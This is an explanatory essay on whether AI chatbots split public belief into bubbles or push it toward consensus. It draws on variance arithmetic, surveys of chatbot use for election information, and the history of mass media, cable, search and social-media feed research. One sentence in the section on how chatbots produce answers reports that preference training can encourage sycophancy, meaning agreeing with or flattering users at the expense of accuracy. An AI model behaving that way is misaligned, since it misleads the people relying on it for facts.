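# Does AI Fragment Belief into Filter Bubbles or Homogenize It Toward Consensus?

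## What do fragmentation and homogenization of belief mean?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. About half of US adults now use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Some of their questions are about politics, science and the news, which people once learned about from newspapers, broadcasters, search engines and each other. One worry about this shift is that chatbots will tell each user roughly what they already believe, so that the public loses its common picture of the world. A seemingly opposite worry is that a handful of models will give everybody much the same answers, so that a whole society comes to think alike and shares the models' mistakes.

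The terms in this debate describe different things. A filter bubble is a narrow range of information that a system selects for a person based on their past behaviour or traits. It can affect a single person, who may not know it exists. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear one another and distrust outside sources, so an outside report may reach them without changing their beliefs. Polarization is a growing distance between the beliefs of opposed groups. Affective polarization is dislike between the groups, which can rise even when their beliefs do not change. Homogenization is a fall in the range of beliefs across a whole population. Fragmentation is a looser term for a public breaking into groups with fewer beliefs in common. When there are only two groups, it means much the same as polarization.

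A filter bubble limits what people see, while polarization and homogenization concern what people believe. What people see does not automatically determine what they believe. Two neighbours can read the same article about a tax cut and come away further apart, while strangers who follow entirely different sources can agree. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026), a conceptual paper, sets three conditions for saying that a person has handed over the forming of a belief to an AI system. The person must adopt the belief because of the system's output (uptake), then reason from it or act on it (formation), and continue to do so at other times and in other settings (integration). In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a model where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly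 and in time comes to identify with the sort of people who shop there, although the newcomer's own values might have led to the cheaper ALDI.

Millions of people could receive the same suggestion from a chatbot, and most could ignore it. A study that compares chatbots' answers therefore measures the variety of what people see. To learn about belief, a researcher has to ask people what they believe, ideally before and after they see the answers.

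### Distance between camps and spread within them

Some arithmetic helps to keep the two worries apart. Put opinion on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means that AI poses no serious danger and 10 that it will almost certainly bring catastrophe. The usual measure of how far opinions differ is the variance, which is the average squared distance between each person's opinion and the mean of the population. When a population consists of groups, its variance splits exactly into two parts:

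total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

The between-group part is the average squared distance of the group means from the overall mean. The within-group part is the average of the variances inside the groups. (In both averages a larger group counts for more.) For two camps of equal size, with means a distance *d* apart and the same standard deviation *s* inside each camp, this becomes

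total variance = (*d*/2)² + *s*²

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is roughly how far a typical member is from their own camp's mean. Suppose the camps start with means of 3 and 7, each with a standard deviation of 2. Each mean is 2 points from the overall mean of 5, so the between-camp variance is 4. The within-camp variance is also 4, so the total is 8. Opinion might then change in at least three ways.

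| Case | Camp means | Standard deviation in each camp | Between camps | Within camps | Total variance | Share between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 and 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Fragmentation | 1 and 9 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 94% |
| Homogenization | 4.5 and 5.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Two internal consensuses | 3 and 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% |

The spread inside each camp halves in all three cases, so someone who talked only to their own side would notice less disagreement there each time. Fragmentation and homogenization both involve conformity within camps, so the two worries are not strict opposites. They differ in what happens to the distance between the camps.

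In the last row, total variance falls from 8 to 5, so the public becomes more homogeneous by the definition above. But the camps are as far apart as before, and the gap between them now accounts for 80% of the variance, up from 50%. If opinion inside each camp follows a bell curve, the share of the lower camp on the other camp's side of the midpoint falls from about 16% to about 2%. The same data could therefore support a finding of convergence or of division, depending on whether a researcher reports only the total variance or the between-camp share.

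Fragmentation can also happen without the camps moving. If a model encouraged each user's personal quirks, in no common direction, the camps' means would stay at 3 and 7 while the spread around them grew. With a standard deviation of 3 within each camp, the total variance would reach 13. Variance doesn't measure accuracy, so a public whose beliefs cluster tightly around 5 may still be wrong.

### Global village or cyber-Balkans?

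Researchers asked an early form of this question about the internet. In the 1990s, policymakers were extending internet access on the assumption that it would increase the exchange of information across society. Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, then both at MIT, doubted that it necessarily would. They asked whether the internet would produce a "global village" or "cyber-Balkans", a world of separate communities with little contact between them.

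Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) formulated the question mathematically in *Electronic Communities*. Each person in their model has a knowledge profile, a list of how much they know about each topic. The similarity of two people is the cosine of the angle between their profiles. It is 1 if they know about the same topics in the same proportions and 0 if their knowledge does not overlap. A separate index measures how cut off communities are from each other. It is 0 when everyone belongs to every community and 1 when no two communities share a member.

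If people had unlimited attention, connecting everyone to everyone would raise similarity to 1 and lower the index to 0, which is the global village. But each person can keep up with only so many contacts. Geography used to determine many of them, so the butcher, the brewer and the baker of a small town met because they lived there. Once distance stops mattering, the baker can spend all day with other bakers. In an illustration with twelve people of three types, switching from local contacts to worldwide contacts of one's own type cuts average similarity from 0.77 to 0.27 and raises the index from 0.35 to 1.

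Even a mild preference is enough. In another illustration everyone already has worldwide access and two contacts. When each person reserves just one of the two for their own type, the index climbs from 0.49 to 0.84. The mechanism also runs in reverse, because people with a taste for variety will use the same technology to mix more than their town allowed. That is why the journal version, by Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (2005), treats the outcome as open. Preferences, rather than geography or technology, become the main thing that decides where communities begin and end, according to *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?*

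Two features of this work also apply to AI. First, in its model, narrower contact makes the members of a group more alike while separating the groups, which is similar to the last row of the table. Second, its indices measure knowledge and contact, so they describe what people see rather than what they believe. Communities that are completely separate on these measures could still agree about most things.

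The 1997 model differs from chatbot use in one respect: people in the model shape what they learn mainly by choosing whom to listen to, whereas a chatbot user chooses a question and a company's system composes the reply. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson did, however, foresee filters that would act for people without their knowledge. If everyone devotes some of their limited attention to one source that gives them all the same answer, their profiles should grow more similar, but they may diverge if the source adapts to each person.

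### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text, over and over, across an enormous collection of writing. Guingrich and colleagues note that such collections tend to include religious texts, political manifestos and philosophy papers, so the model can produce a great many points of view. A later round of training narrows the range. People compare alternative answers, or another model does so in their place, and the developer adjusts the model so that the preferred kind of answer becomes more likely. This is where much of a chatbot's usual tone comes from, and much of its usual stance on contested questions. (It can also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.)

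All this happens before any user types a word, and everyone who uses that version gets the result. In that sense it is a shared model, one that gives all its users roughly the same default answers. The wording may differ from one user to another because the system picks its words with some randomness.

Differences between users affect a model's answers mostly through the text it receives when they ask a question. That text contains the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, material from any web pages the system found, and sometimes a memory of the user. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy explains in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) that ChatGPT's memory combines earlier conversations to tailor later replies, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory switched off, a model can often still see the user's full name,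 general location and usage data. Personalization means changing an answer based on what the system knows or infers about the user. Researchers who send their test questions through a developer's interface instead of a real person's account will miss most of it.

Users also tell chatbots a good deal about themselves, so a chatbot can personalize its answers without a memory feature. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a graphic designer in West Virginia spends hours going over a ballot with ChatGPT and tells it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement.

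Training makes the answers that different users get more alike, while memory and conversation can make them differ. Web search could do either, depending on whether it leads everyone to the same few pages. Outsiders cannot simply look up which effect is stronger. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources.

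### How many people ask AI about politics?

Estimates of the share of US adults using AI for election information in 2026 range from 8% to 40%. The Center for Information Technology Policy attributes this range to how pollsters ask the question. The low figure comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). The high figure, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, is the share who have used AI for election-related information.

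Pew asked only whether people were using chatbots, at that time, to find information about one particular set of elections. Broader questions produce higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so as many as 44% do so at least occasionally. The percentage also depends on which population is counted. Pew's 8% of all adults is 15% of chatbot users, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) also reports 15%, but as the share of registered voters who in May planned to seek political information from chatbots.

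The amount of use required to count someone as a user may matter most of all. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported that in August 3% of adults got news from chatbots often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The share of users is 15% if only those who answered "often" or "sometimes" count, and 35% if those who answered "rarely" are included. Gallup used a stricter threshold and found that 7% of adults rely on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news and information, according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026).

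Use is growing regardless of how survey questions are worded. Haner reports that the share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year, though only 1% of adults call chatbots their preferred way of getting news. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of chatbots had risen from 6% to 11% since 2024, and use of AI-powered search results from 7% to 15%.

Most of these counts omit AI search, which is a large gap. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Someone who looks up a candidate and reads only the summary has learned about politics from AI, but may truthfully tell a pollster that they never ask a chatbot about politics. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, when a survey in Britain asked about chatbots and AI search in a single question, one in five adults reported using them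 for information about the 2026 elections there.

In Pew's October survey, 76% of people who consult chatbots about elections wanted to know candidates' positions, and 71% were checking something they had heard or read elsewhere (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*). Four in ten, or about 3% of all adults, also asked for suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

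## Did mass media make opinion uniform, as people feared?

Long before chatbots, critics feared that a whole society would come to think alike. Some blamed newspapers, film or broadcasting, and others blamed democracy itself. They also disagreed about whether people would stop holding unusual opinions or only stop voicing them.

### The mass-society critics

The French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville toured the United States in 1831 and concluded in *Democracy in America* that he knew no country with so little "true independence of mind". He wrote that Americans argued freely while the majority was undecided but fell silent once it had decided, even though no law forced them to. A dissenting author kept his property and civil rights but lost his political career, and people who privately agreed with him stayed quiet for fear of being shunned too. Social pressure like this doesn't require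 mass media, and it can silence people without persuading them. Opinion in such a country may be more varied than it looks, and someone who spots an error may have good reason not to mention it.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill put more weight on shared experience. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people of different ranks, trades and neighbourhoods had once lived in something like different worlds, but "now read the same things, listen to the same things, see the same things". He attributed the change to schooling, better communications, commerce and the growing power of public opinion over politicians. He also thought newspapers played a part, since most people now took their opinions from journalists much like themselves, writing on the spur of the moment, rather than from churchmen, statesmen or books.

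Mill thought uniform opinion could change as often as fashions in dress, provided that everyone changed together. He feared that people would lose the chance to compare their way of life with others. In his account, people usually notice a fault in how they live because they see someone living differently, and those who go long enough without seeing differences become unable to imagine them.

By the 1940s, critics suspected industry of making opinion uniform. In *The Culture Industry* (1944), Adorno and Horkheimer, German philosophers in exile in America, argued that film, radio and magazines had become one system because a few companies controlled them and those companies depended on still larger ones. Broadcasters relied on the electrical industry, and film studios relied on the banks. They contrasted the telephone, which lets both people speak, with radio, which makes everyone a listener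 to much the same programmes, with no means of reply.

Adorno and Horkheimer also argued that products could be tailored to different groups and still be uniform. Studios made expensive films and cheap ones, and magazines sold at several prices, but in their view these differences served mainly to sort customers into types, and the products each type received were fundamentally alike. Their essay offers no evidence about audiences, however. They inferred what people thought from what the studios made.

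The American sociologist C. Wright Mills (2000) gave a more exact version of this fear in *The Power Elite*, first published in 1956, which used four tests to distinguish a "public" from a "mass". In a public, about as many people express opinions as receive them, anyone can answer back at once, discussion can lead to effective action, and the authorities do not penetrate the discussion. In a mass, a few people speak to millions who cannot effectively reply, and the authorities control how opinion turns into action. Mills placed the United States somewhere between the two and thought it was moving towards the mass.

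Two of his observations complicate the picture. People tend to choose media that they already agree with, Mills noted, so a magazine or radio programme often reinforces the views of a steady following. And advertisers had learned that mass persuasion was not enough, because friends, relatives and colleagues "resist and refract" what the media tell them. (Mills's own wording is "resists and refracts", of the public that such circles make up.)

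The opposite fear is also old. According to Indicator's *We have always worried about new forms of communication*, the American sociologist Charles Cooley, born in 1864, worried that easy access to books was making readers more individualistic, because they formed ties with distant or imaginary people and broke away from their surroundings. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides media into converging ones, which bring a population's picture of reality closer together, and diverging ones, which drive it apart. His classic example of a diverging medium is the printing press, which spread Protestant ideas and let scholars compare texts side by side and find contradictions. His main example of a converging medium is network television news.

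### Conversation between the broadcast and the listener

Mills knew about the resistance of personal circles partly from supervising fieldwork in Decatur, Illinois, for the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Lazarsfeld had already tried to measure how far a press and radio campaign could change votes. For *The People's Choice* (1944), he, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet had interviewers repeatedly question about 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. The campaign converted only about 8% of them from one side to the other and reinforced an existing choice for about half.

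Many of these voters said other people, rather than radio or print, had influenced their decision. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues suggested that ideas often travel in two steps, from the media to "opinion leaders" who follow the subject closely, and then from those leaders to the people around them. The Decatur study, which Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld reported in *Personal Influence* (1955), examined the second step. Interviewers asked some 800 women about recent decisions on groceries, fashion, films and public affairs, and about who had influenced them. Opinion leaders turned up at every social level, and the women others consulted about fashion were often not the ones they consulted about politics.

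If most people hear about a broadcast through separate conversations, the same programme may not lead them to the same beliefs. Joseph Klapper reviewed the research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) and concluded that the media mostly reinforce existing opinions and seldom convert anyone on their own. This became known as the limited-effects view.

This evidence counts against the idea of a helpless audience, but less clearly against the fear of uniformity. The sociologist Todd Gitlin objected in 1978 that such studies looked for short-term changes of mind between options already on offer. If the media kept a third option out of sight for decades, or steadily supported what people already believed, the Ohio interviews would have recorded reinforcement or no effect. Opinion leaders can also make their own circles more alike. In the variance formula, that reduces the spread within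 groups without changing the distance between them. Both studies also took place before most American homes had a television.

### Did heavy viewers drift towards a mainstream?

George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, looked for slow effects of television that a study of one campaign would miss. From 1967 his group recorded what television drama showed and compared it with what viewers believed about the world. By the end of the 1970s the data covered 1,674 programmes and 4,785 major characters, according to *Trends in Network Television Drama and Viewer Conceptions of Social Reality, 1967-1979* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980). The researchers compared heavy viewers with light ones because almost everyone had television by then, so they could not compare people with and without it.

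In *Mainstreaming of America*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues introduced the term "mainstreaming" for a pattern they expected, in which groups that would otherwise differ hold more similar views if they watch a lot of television. Suppose that 30% of liberals and 60% of conservatives agree with a statement among light viewers, but 45% and 55% agree among heavy viewers. The gap is 10 points instead of 30, and mainstreaming is a possible explanation. The group reported patterns of this kind on political questions in "Charting the Mainstream" (1982). On race and personal freedoms, the gap closed largely because liberals who watched a lot of television gave more conservative answers, so the two groups did not meet in the middle.

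Critics doubted that television was the cause. Heavy viewers are on average older and poorer than light viewers and spend more time at home. In a 1979 Toronto survey, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that the link between viewing and fear of crime largely disappeared once they controlled for neighbourhood crime. People in dangerous areas watched more television and had more to fear. When Paul Hirsch reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner's group had used and controlled for several viewer characteristics at once, most of the relationships vanished. People who watched no television were in some respects more fearful than those who watched a little.

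Hirsch also objected to the theory's flexibility. Gerbner's group had a second concept, resonance, in which television has an especially strong effect on people whose lives resemble what they see on screen. Mainstreaming could explain groups moving together and resonance could explain groups moving apart, so hardly any result would refute the theory.

The approach has survived, with more modest claims. According to Chan and Liang (2023), Morgan and Shanahan found in 2017 that television viewing had no direct relationship with support for Donald Trump. But heavy viewers were more likely to hold authoritarian values, and people with those values were more likely to support Trump. This indirect link is still a correlation, but it was stronger among liberals than among other groups, roughly as mainstreaming predicts.

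### Why three networks made much the same news

Three national networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, dominated American television in the 1950s and 1960s. The average local market had three stations in 1965. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at the dinner hour were tuned to a network newscast, according to a history by Charles Ponce de Leon that Matthews cites. By the mid-1970s the figure was 75%. These figures exclude televisions that were off, so they don't mean that 90% of Americans watched the news.

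With so few rivals, competition made them more alike. The economist Peter Steiner worked out the logic for radio in 1952. Suppose that 80% of the audience wants middle-of-the-road programmes and 20% wants something else. Three stations that all serve the majority get about 27% of the audience each. A station that switched to the minority would get only 20%, so none does. With four stations serving the majority, each gets 20% and would get the same share by switching. With five, each gets 16%, so one of them gains by serving the minority.

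Regulation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, pushed in the same direction, as did the way journalists worked. Ponce de Leon describes their "overwhelming reliance" on politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important organizations, which gave viewers the impression that everyone who mattered held views within a narrow range. The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, similarly argues that the era's neutral style kept dissident voices at the margins. National television may also have reduced its local competition. Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, in *Media Competition and News Diets*, argue that its arrival threatened newspapers that bundled local stories with national news from the wire services.

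### What happened when television arrived

The best evidence on whether this sameness reached politics comes from the years when some places had television and others did not. The government halted the building of stations during the Second World War, and the FCC stopped issuing new licences from 1948 until the early 1950s while it reorganized the spectrum. Some towns therefore got television years later than others for reasons that had little to do with their politics. In *Media and Polarization*, Campante and Hojman (2010) used these delays to compare about 2,900 counties from 1940 to 1967, borrowing the approach of Matthew Gentzkow's earlier work on voter turnout.

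They measured a county's position by the voting record of its member of the House of Representatives, on a standard scale from roughly −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). "Relative polarization" is the distance between that score and the average for all counties in the same year. They compared each county with its own past and allowed each region to have its own trend. The estimates below are from the version without further demographic controls.

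| Outcome | Change per year of television | Change over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Representative's distance from the average county | −0.0056 | −0.11 |
| Representative's distance from the centre of the scale | −0.0031 | −0.06 |
| Gap between the two parties' vote shares | −0.33 points | −6.7 points |
| Turnout | −0.14 points | −2.8 points |

The first effect is large, about one standard deviation of relative polarization over two decades, and it barely changes when Campante and Hojman control for population, race, urbanization and education. The effect on turnout almost disappears with those controls.

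The economists considered two ways in which television could have done this. With less variety on offer, people who would have picked a partisan newspaper watch the same moderate programmes as everyone else, and their views move closer together. Campante and Hojman call this the variety effect. Alternatively, television is easier to follow than a newspaper, so it draws less interested people into voting. These tend to be moderates, and parties then moderate to win them, even if nobody has changed their mind. This is the composition effect. (In their model it holds for winner-take-all elections and reverses under proportional representation.)

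The composition effect should raise turnout by bringing in new voters, whereas the variety effect should lower it, because a narrower choice between the parties gives people less reason to vote. Television raised turnout in counties where few homes had owned a radio and lowered it where most had one, so both effects seem to have been at work. But television reduced polarization most in the richest third of counties, where the composition effect should have been weak. Its yearly effect was −0.0118 there and −0.0021 in the poorest third. Campante and Hojman conclude that the variety effect mattered more.

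Radio showed a similar pattern in the 1930s. Exposure to national network stations was associated with lower polarization, while exposure to independent stations was not detectably related to it. This is only a correlation, because there was no accident of licensing to help isolate radio's effect. *Media and polarization* (Campante, 2013), the published version of the work, draws the same conclusion about television and allows that radio may also have worked by motivating more people to vote.

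These results support the mass-society critics up to a point, but they are about politicians, and the evidence on voters is weaker. The gap between the parties' vote shares narrowed, but the estimate is no longer statistically significant when Campante and Hojman include every county without demographic controls. Their main measure is also limited. It is based on how far representatives were from the overall average, so it cannot distinguish a smaller distance between the parties from a smaller spread within them.

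### What cable viewers chose

Cable television reversed the conditions of Steiner's example. Mihm notes that the number of national cable networks grew from 82 to 174 in the six years to 1998. In *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Markus Prior put more weight on viewers' choice between news and entertainment than on conservatives and liberals moving apart by choosing channels to their taste.

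In the network era, people who did not care for politics often watched the evening news anyway, because every channel was showing it, and they learned something by accident. Cable let them watch a film instead, and it let people who liked news watch it all day. Prior found that among people with cable or internet access, those with a stronger preference for entertainment knew less about politics and voted less. Among people without either, the preference made much less difference.

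The people who tuned out were less partisan than those who stayed, so elections could become more polarized without anyone's opinions changing. Suppose that 60 partisans and 40 moderates vote. If half the moderates lose interest and stay home, partisans go from 60% of the electorate to 75%. Campante and Hojman think this account neglects how media changes people's views, including through entertainment, which carries its own political cues. If Prior is right, part of the broadcast era's apparent consensus came from bringing indifferent people to the polls, and much less of it from making people think alike.

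### How a uniform press handled its own errors

Daniel Hallin's *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American reporting on Vietnam, divides the subjects journalists cover into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume that everyone agrees and feel no duty to present another side. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which contains the disputes between parties and candidates, they are expected to be balanced and neutral. In the sphere of deviance, they ignore or mock views they consider unworthy of a hearing. A false belief is hardest to correct in the sphere of consensus, because reporters don't look for an opposing view and anyone who offers one sounds like a crank.

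The limits on what journalists can say change over time. In 1961 CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging segregation on buses in the South. Matthews writes that a few years later a journalist could say the same things without trouble, because attitudes in the country and its newsrooms had changed.

Press coverage of Vietnam changed more slowly. In August 1964 the Johnson administration announced that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second attack never happened, but the press reported it as fact, and Congress authorized the use of force with only two senators voting against. Hallin's analysis of the *New York Times* and the network evening news found that coverage relied heavily on officials and largely accepted their view of the war in its early years. It became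 more critical as officials and members of Congress began to disagree openly. By this account, journalists responded to that disagreement more than they caused it.

On 27 February 1968 Walter Cronkite, who presented the *CBS Evening News*, told viewers that the Vietnam War was heading for a stalemate and that the United States should negotiate. Communist forces had just attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, after months of official optimism. On 31 March President Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not run again.

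In *The Powers That Be* (1979), the journalist David Halberstam treated the broadcast as a turning point, and Johnson is popularly said to have remarked that if he had lost Cronkite, he had lost middle America. W. Joseph Campbell, a historian of journalism, disputes this in *Getting It Wrong* (2010). Johnson was at a birthday party in Texas when the programme aired, and there is no good evidence that he saw it later. Public opinion had already started to turn by October 1967, when Gallup found more Americans calling the war a mistake (47%) than saying it was not (44%). The political scientist John Mueller showed that support for the Korean War had fallen similarly as casualties mounted, although far fewer homes had television then. The broadcast may still have influenced officials, who knew how many voters trusted Cronkite, but it is unlikely to have suddenly changed the public's mind. Matthews,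 citing the critic Louis Menand, adds that such moments were rare and that network news usually made it hard to challenge the dominant account.

That winter, according to Gallup, the share of Americans who called themselves hawks fell from about 60% in early February to about 40% in mid-March. The fighting, the casualties and politicians' doubts all reached the public in those weeks, so nobody can isolate the effect of the news. But most hawks and doves were watching the same few programmes, from presenters both sides trusted, so neither side could easily avoid bad news about the war. That is probably the main advantage of a shared medium when it has the facts right, but such a medium can also spread a mistake to both sides. Peter Braestrup, who had reported from Vietnam, argued in *Big Story* (1977) that the press misread Tet by presenting a costly military failure for the attackers as a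 disaster for the Americans. If so, journalists moved together from one mistake towards another, much like the changes of fashion Mill described.

The reporting on Iraq in 2002 and 2003 is a useful comparison because Americans by then had hundreds of channels and the web. Most large news organizations still repeated the government's false claim that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In Congress, 156 members voted against authorizing the invasion, and journalists treated whether to invade as open to legitimate debate. They came much closer to treating the existence of the weapons as settled.

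Having many outlets did not help much when so many of them relied on the same senior officials and Iraqi exiles. Their mistakes were correlated errors, which several people make together because they share a source. On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported, on the word of officials, that Iraq was seeking aluminium tubes for making nuclear fuel. That morning Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television to support the government's case, so a claim from one source appeared to viewers to come from two.

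Knight Ridder, which owned about thirty regional newspapers, got the story largely right. Its reporters Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel spoke to intelligence, military and diplomatic staff below the top ranks, and reported that many of them doubted the evidence. Their articles appeared before the invasion but had little influence. Knight Ridder owned no paper in Washington or New York, where politicians and other editors would have read it, and some of its own papers preferred to print the *Times* version. An editor who ran the sceptical story had to trust it over the reporting of nearly every prestigious competitor.

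After the invasion, inspectors searched Iraq and found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the search, told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong". The *Times* acknowledged in May that some of its coverage "was not as rigorous as it should have been". By then, beliefs about the weapons already differed by news source. In surveys by the Program on International Policy Attitudes in the summer of 2003, 33% of those who relied mainly on Fox News wrongly believed that American forces had found such weapons, compared with 11% of those who relied on public broadcasting. People choose their channels, so the channels may not have caused the whole difference. In July 2006, more than two years after Kay's testimony, half of US adults in a Harris poll still believed Iraq had possessed such weapons when the invasion began.

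## Did search engines and social media create filter bubbles?

Early critics of the web worried that people would hear only what they liked, whereas critics of broadcasting had worried that everyone would hear the same thing. In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted a "Daily Me", a newspaper that each reader designs. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein based a theory of political division on this idea in *Republic.com* (2001).

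### User choice or machine choice?

Sunstein's theory starts from people's freedom to choose what they read. He told Harvard Law School that many people love reading things that confirm their opinions and so sort themselves into like-minded groups, although plenty of diverse views remain available. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, he gives the example of readers who can find many essays calling climate change a hoax, or avoid news of genocide altogether because it upsets them.

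People then become more extreme in like-minded groups, an effect Sunstein calls group polarization. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues had liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change, same-sex civil unions and affirmative action, each with their own side. About sixty people in ten groups gave their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups moved left, the Colorado Springs groups moved right, and members of each group disagreed less with one another than before. This is the fragmentation case from the variance table. Sunstein's explanation is that members of a like-minded group know more arguments for their own side, want each other's approval, and gain confidence from agreement.

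The internet activist Eli Pariser blamed the software instead. He writes in *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011), that people who turn on Fox News have chosen a slanted source and can allow for its bias, but they don't choose personalized filters, whose bias is nearly impossible to see from the inside. He told the New Statesman that the idea came partly from Facebook, which was showing him updates only from friends who shared his politics. He still saw conservatives on Twitter, which personalized much less at the time.

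Democrats and Republicans would read different things under either account, so finding that they do doesn't show which is right. A better test is to compare what a system shows people with what they pick from it. If people go looking for agreeable news anyway, changing an algorithm will do little. The two causes can also work together. Pariser, for example, believed that Facebook had hidden his conservative friends because he clicked on their links less often.

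### What people saw and what they clicked

In one of Pariser's best-known examples, two of his friends searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, and one got investment news while the other got news of the spill. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, looked for similar differences along political lines in people's everyday searches. During the US elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. The researchers also recorded which results the volunteers followed and which other sites they visited. Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did.

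| Average gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites they visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap in search results was small, and differences in age and in the wording of searches explained much of it. People then chose more partisan sites than Google had offered them. The samples were modest (276 people's results in 2018 and 459 in 2020), and the last row doesn't measure choice alone, since some of those visits probably began with a link that another platform's algorithm had selected. Still, the results are evidence against a political filter bubble on Google. Earlier audits had found that it tends to return the same mainstream national outlets to everyone, which is closer to homogenizing what people see than to fragmenting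 it.

Facebook's feed was more one-sided. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined what American adults saw there in summer 2020. The median user got 50% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 15% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. But most of this content was not political, and news made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

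### The 2020 election experiments

Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to test whether seeing mostly like-minded posts affected people's opinions. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook showed some of 23,377 consenting users fewer posts from like-minded sources, whose share fell from 54% to 36%. The share from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%, and most of the replacement posts came from politically mixed sources.

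The change had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of opinion and beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. People partly compensated by becoming more likely to comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

In a companion experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 people on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. A third experiment, which Guess discussed on the Niskanen Center's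 *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, removed reshared posts and also found no change in attitudes.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. The control group in these experiments therefore had a stricter algorithm than usual, and the usual one might have compared less well with a chronological feed.

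### Hostile posts on Twitter and X

Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted which posts a user would like, answer or linger over. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed (the chronological feed). The users then rated all of the posts in random order. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm's posts expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations) and more anger (by 0.47), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17). Users also said they wanted the algorithm's political posts less than those in the chronological feed.

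This problem differs from the one Pariser described. The researchers built a third feed from the posts that users said they wanted, and it had less anger but also fewer posts from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about the same amount towards opponents. In this small pool of about twenty posts per person, showing people what they said they wanted would have produced more of a bubble than the algorithm did.

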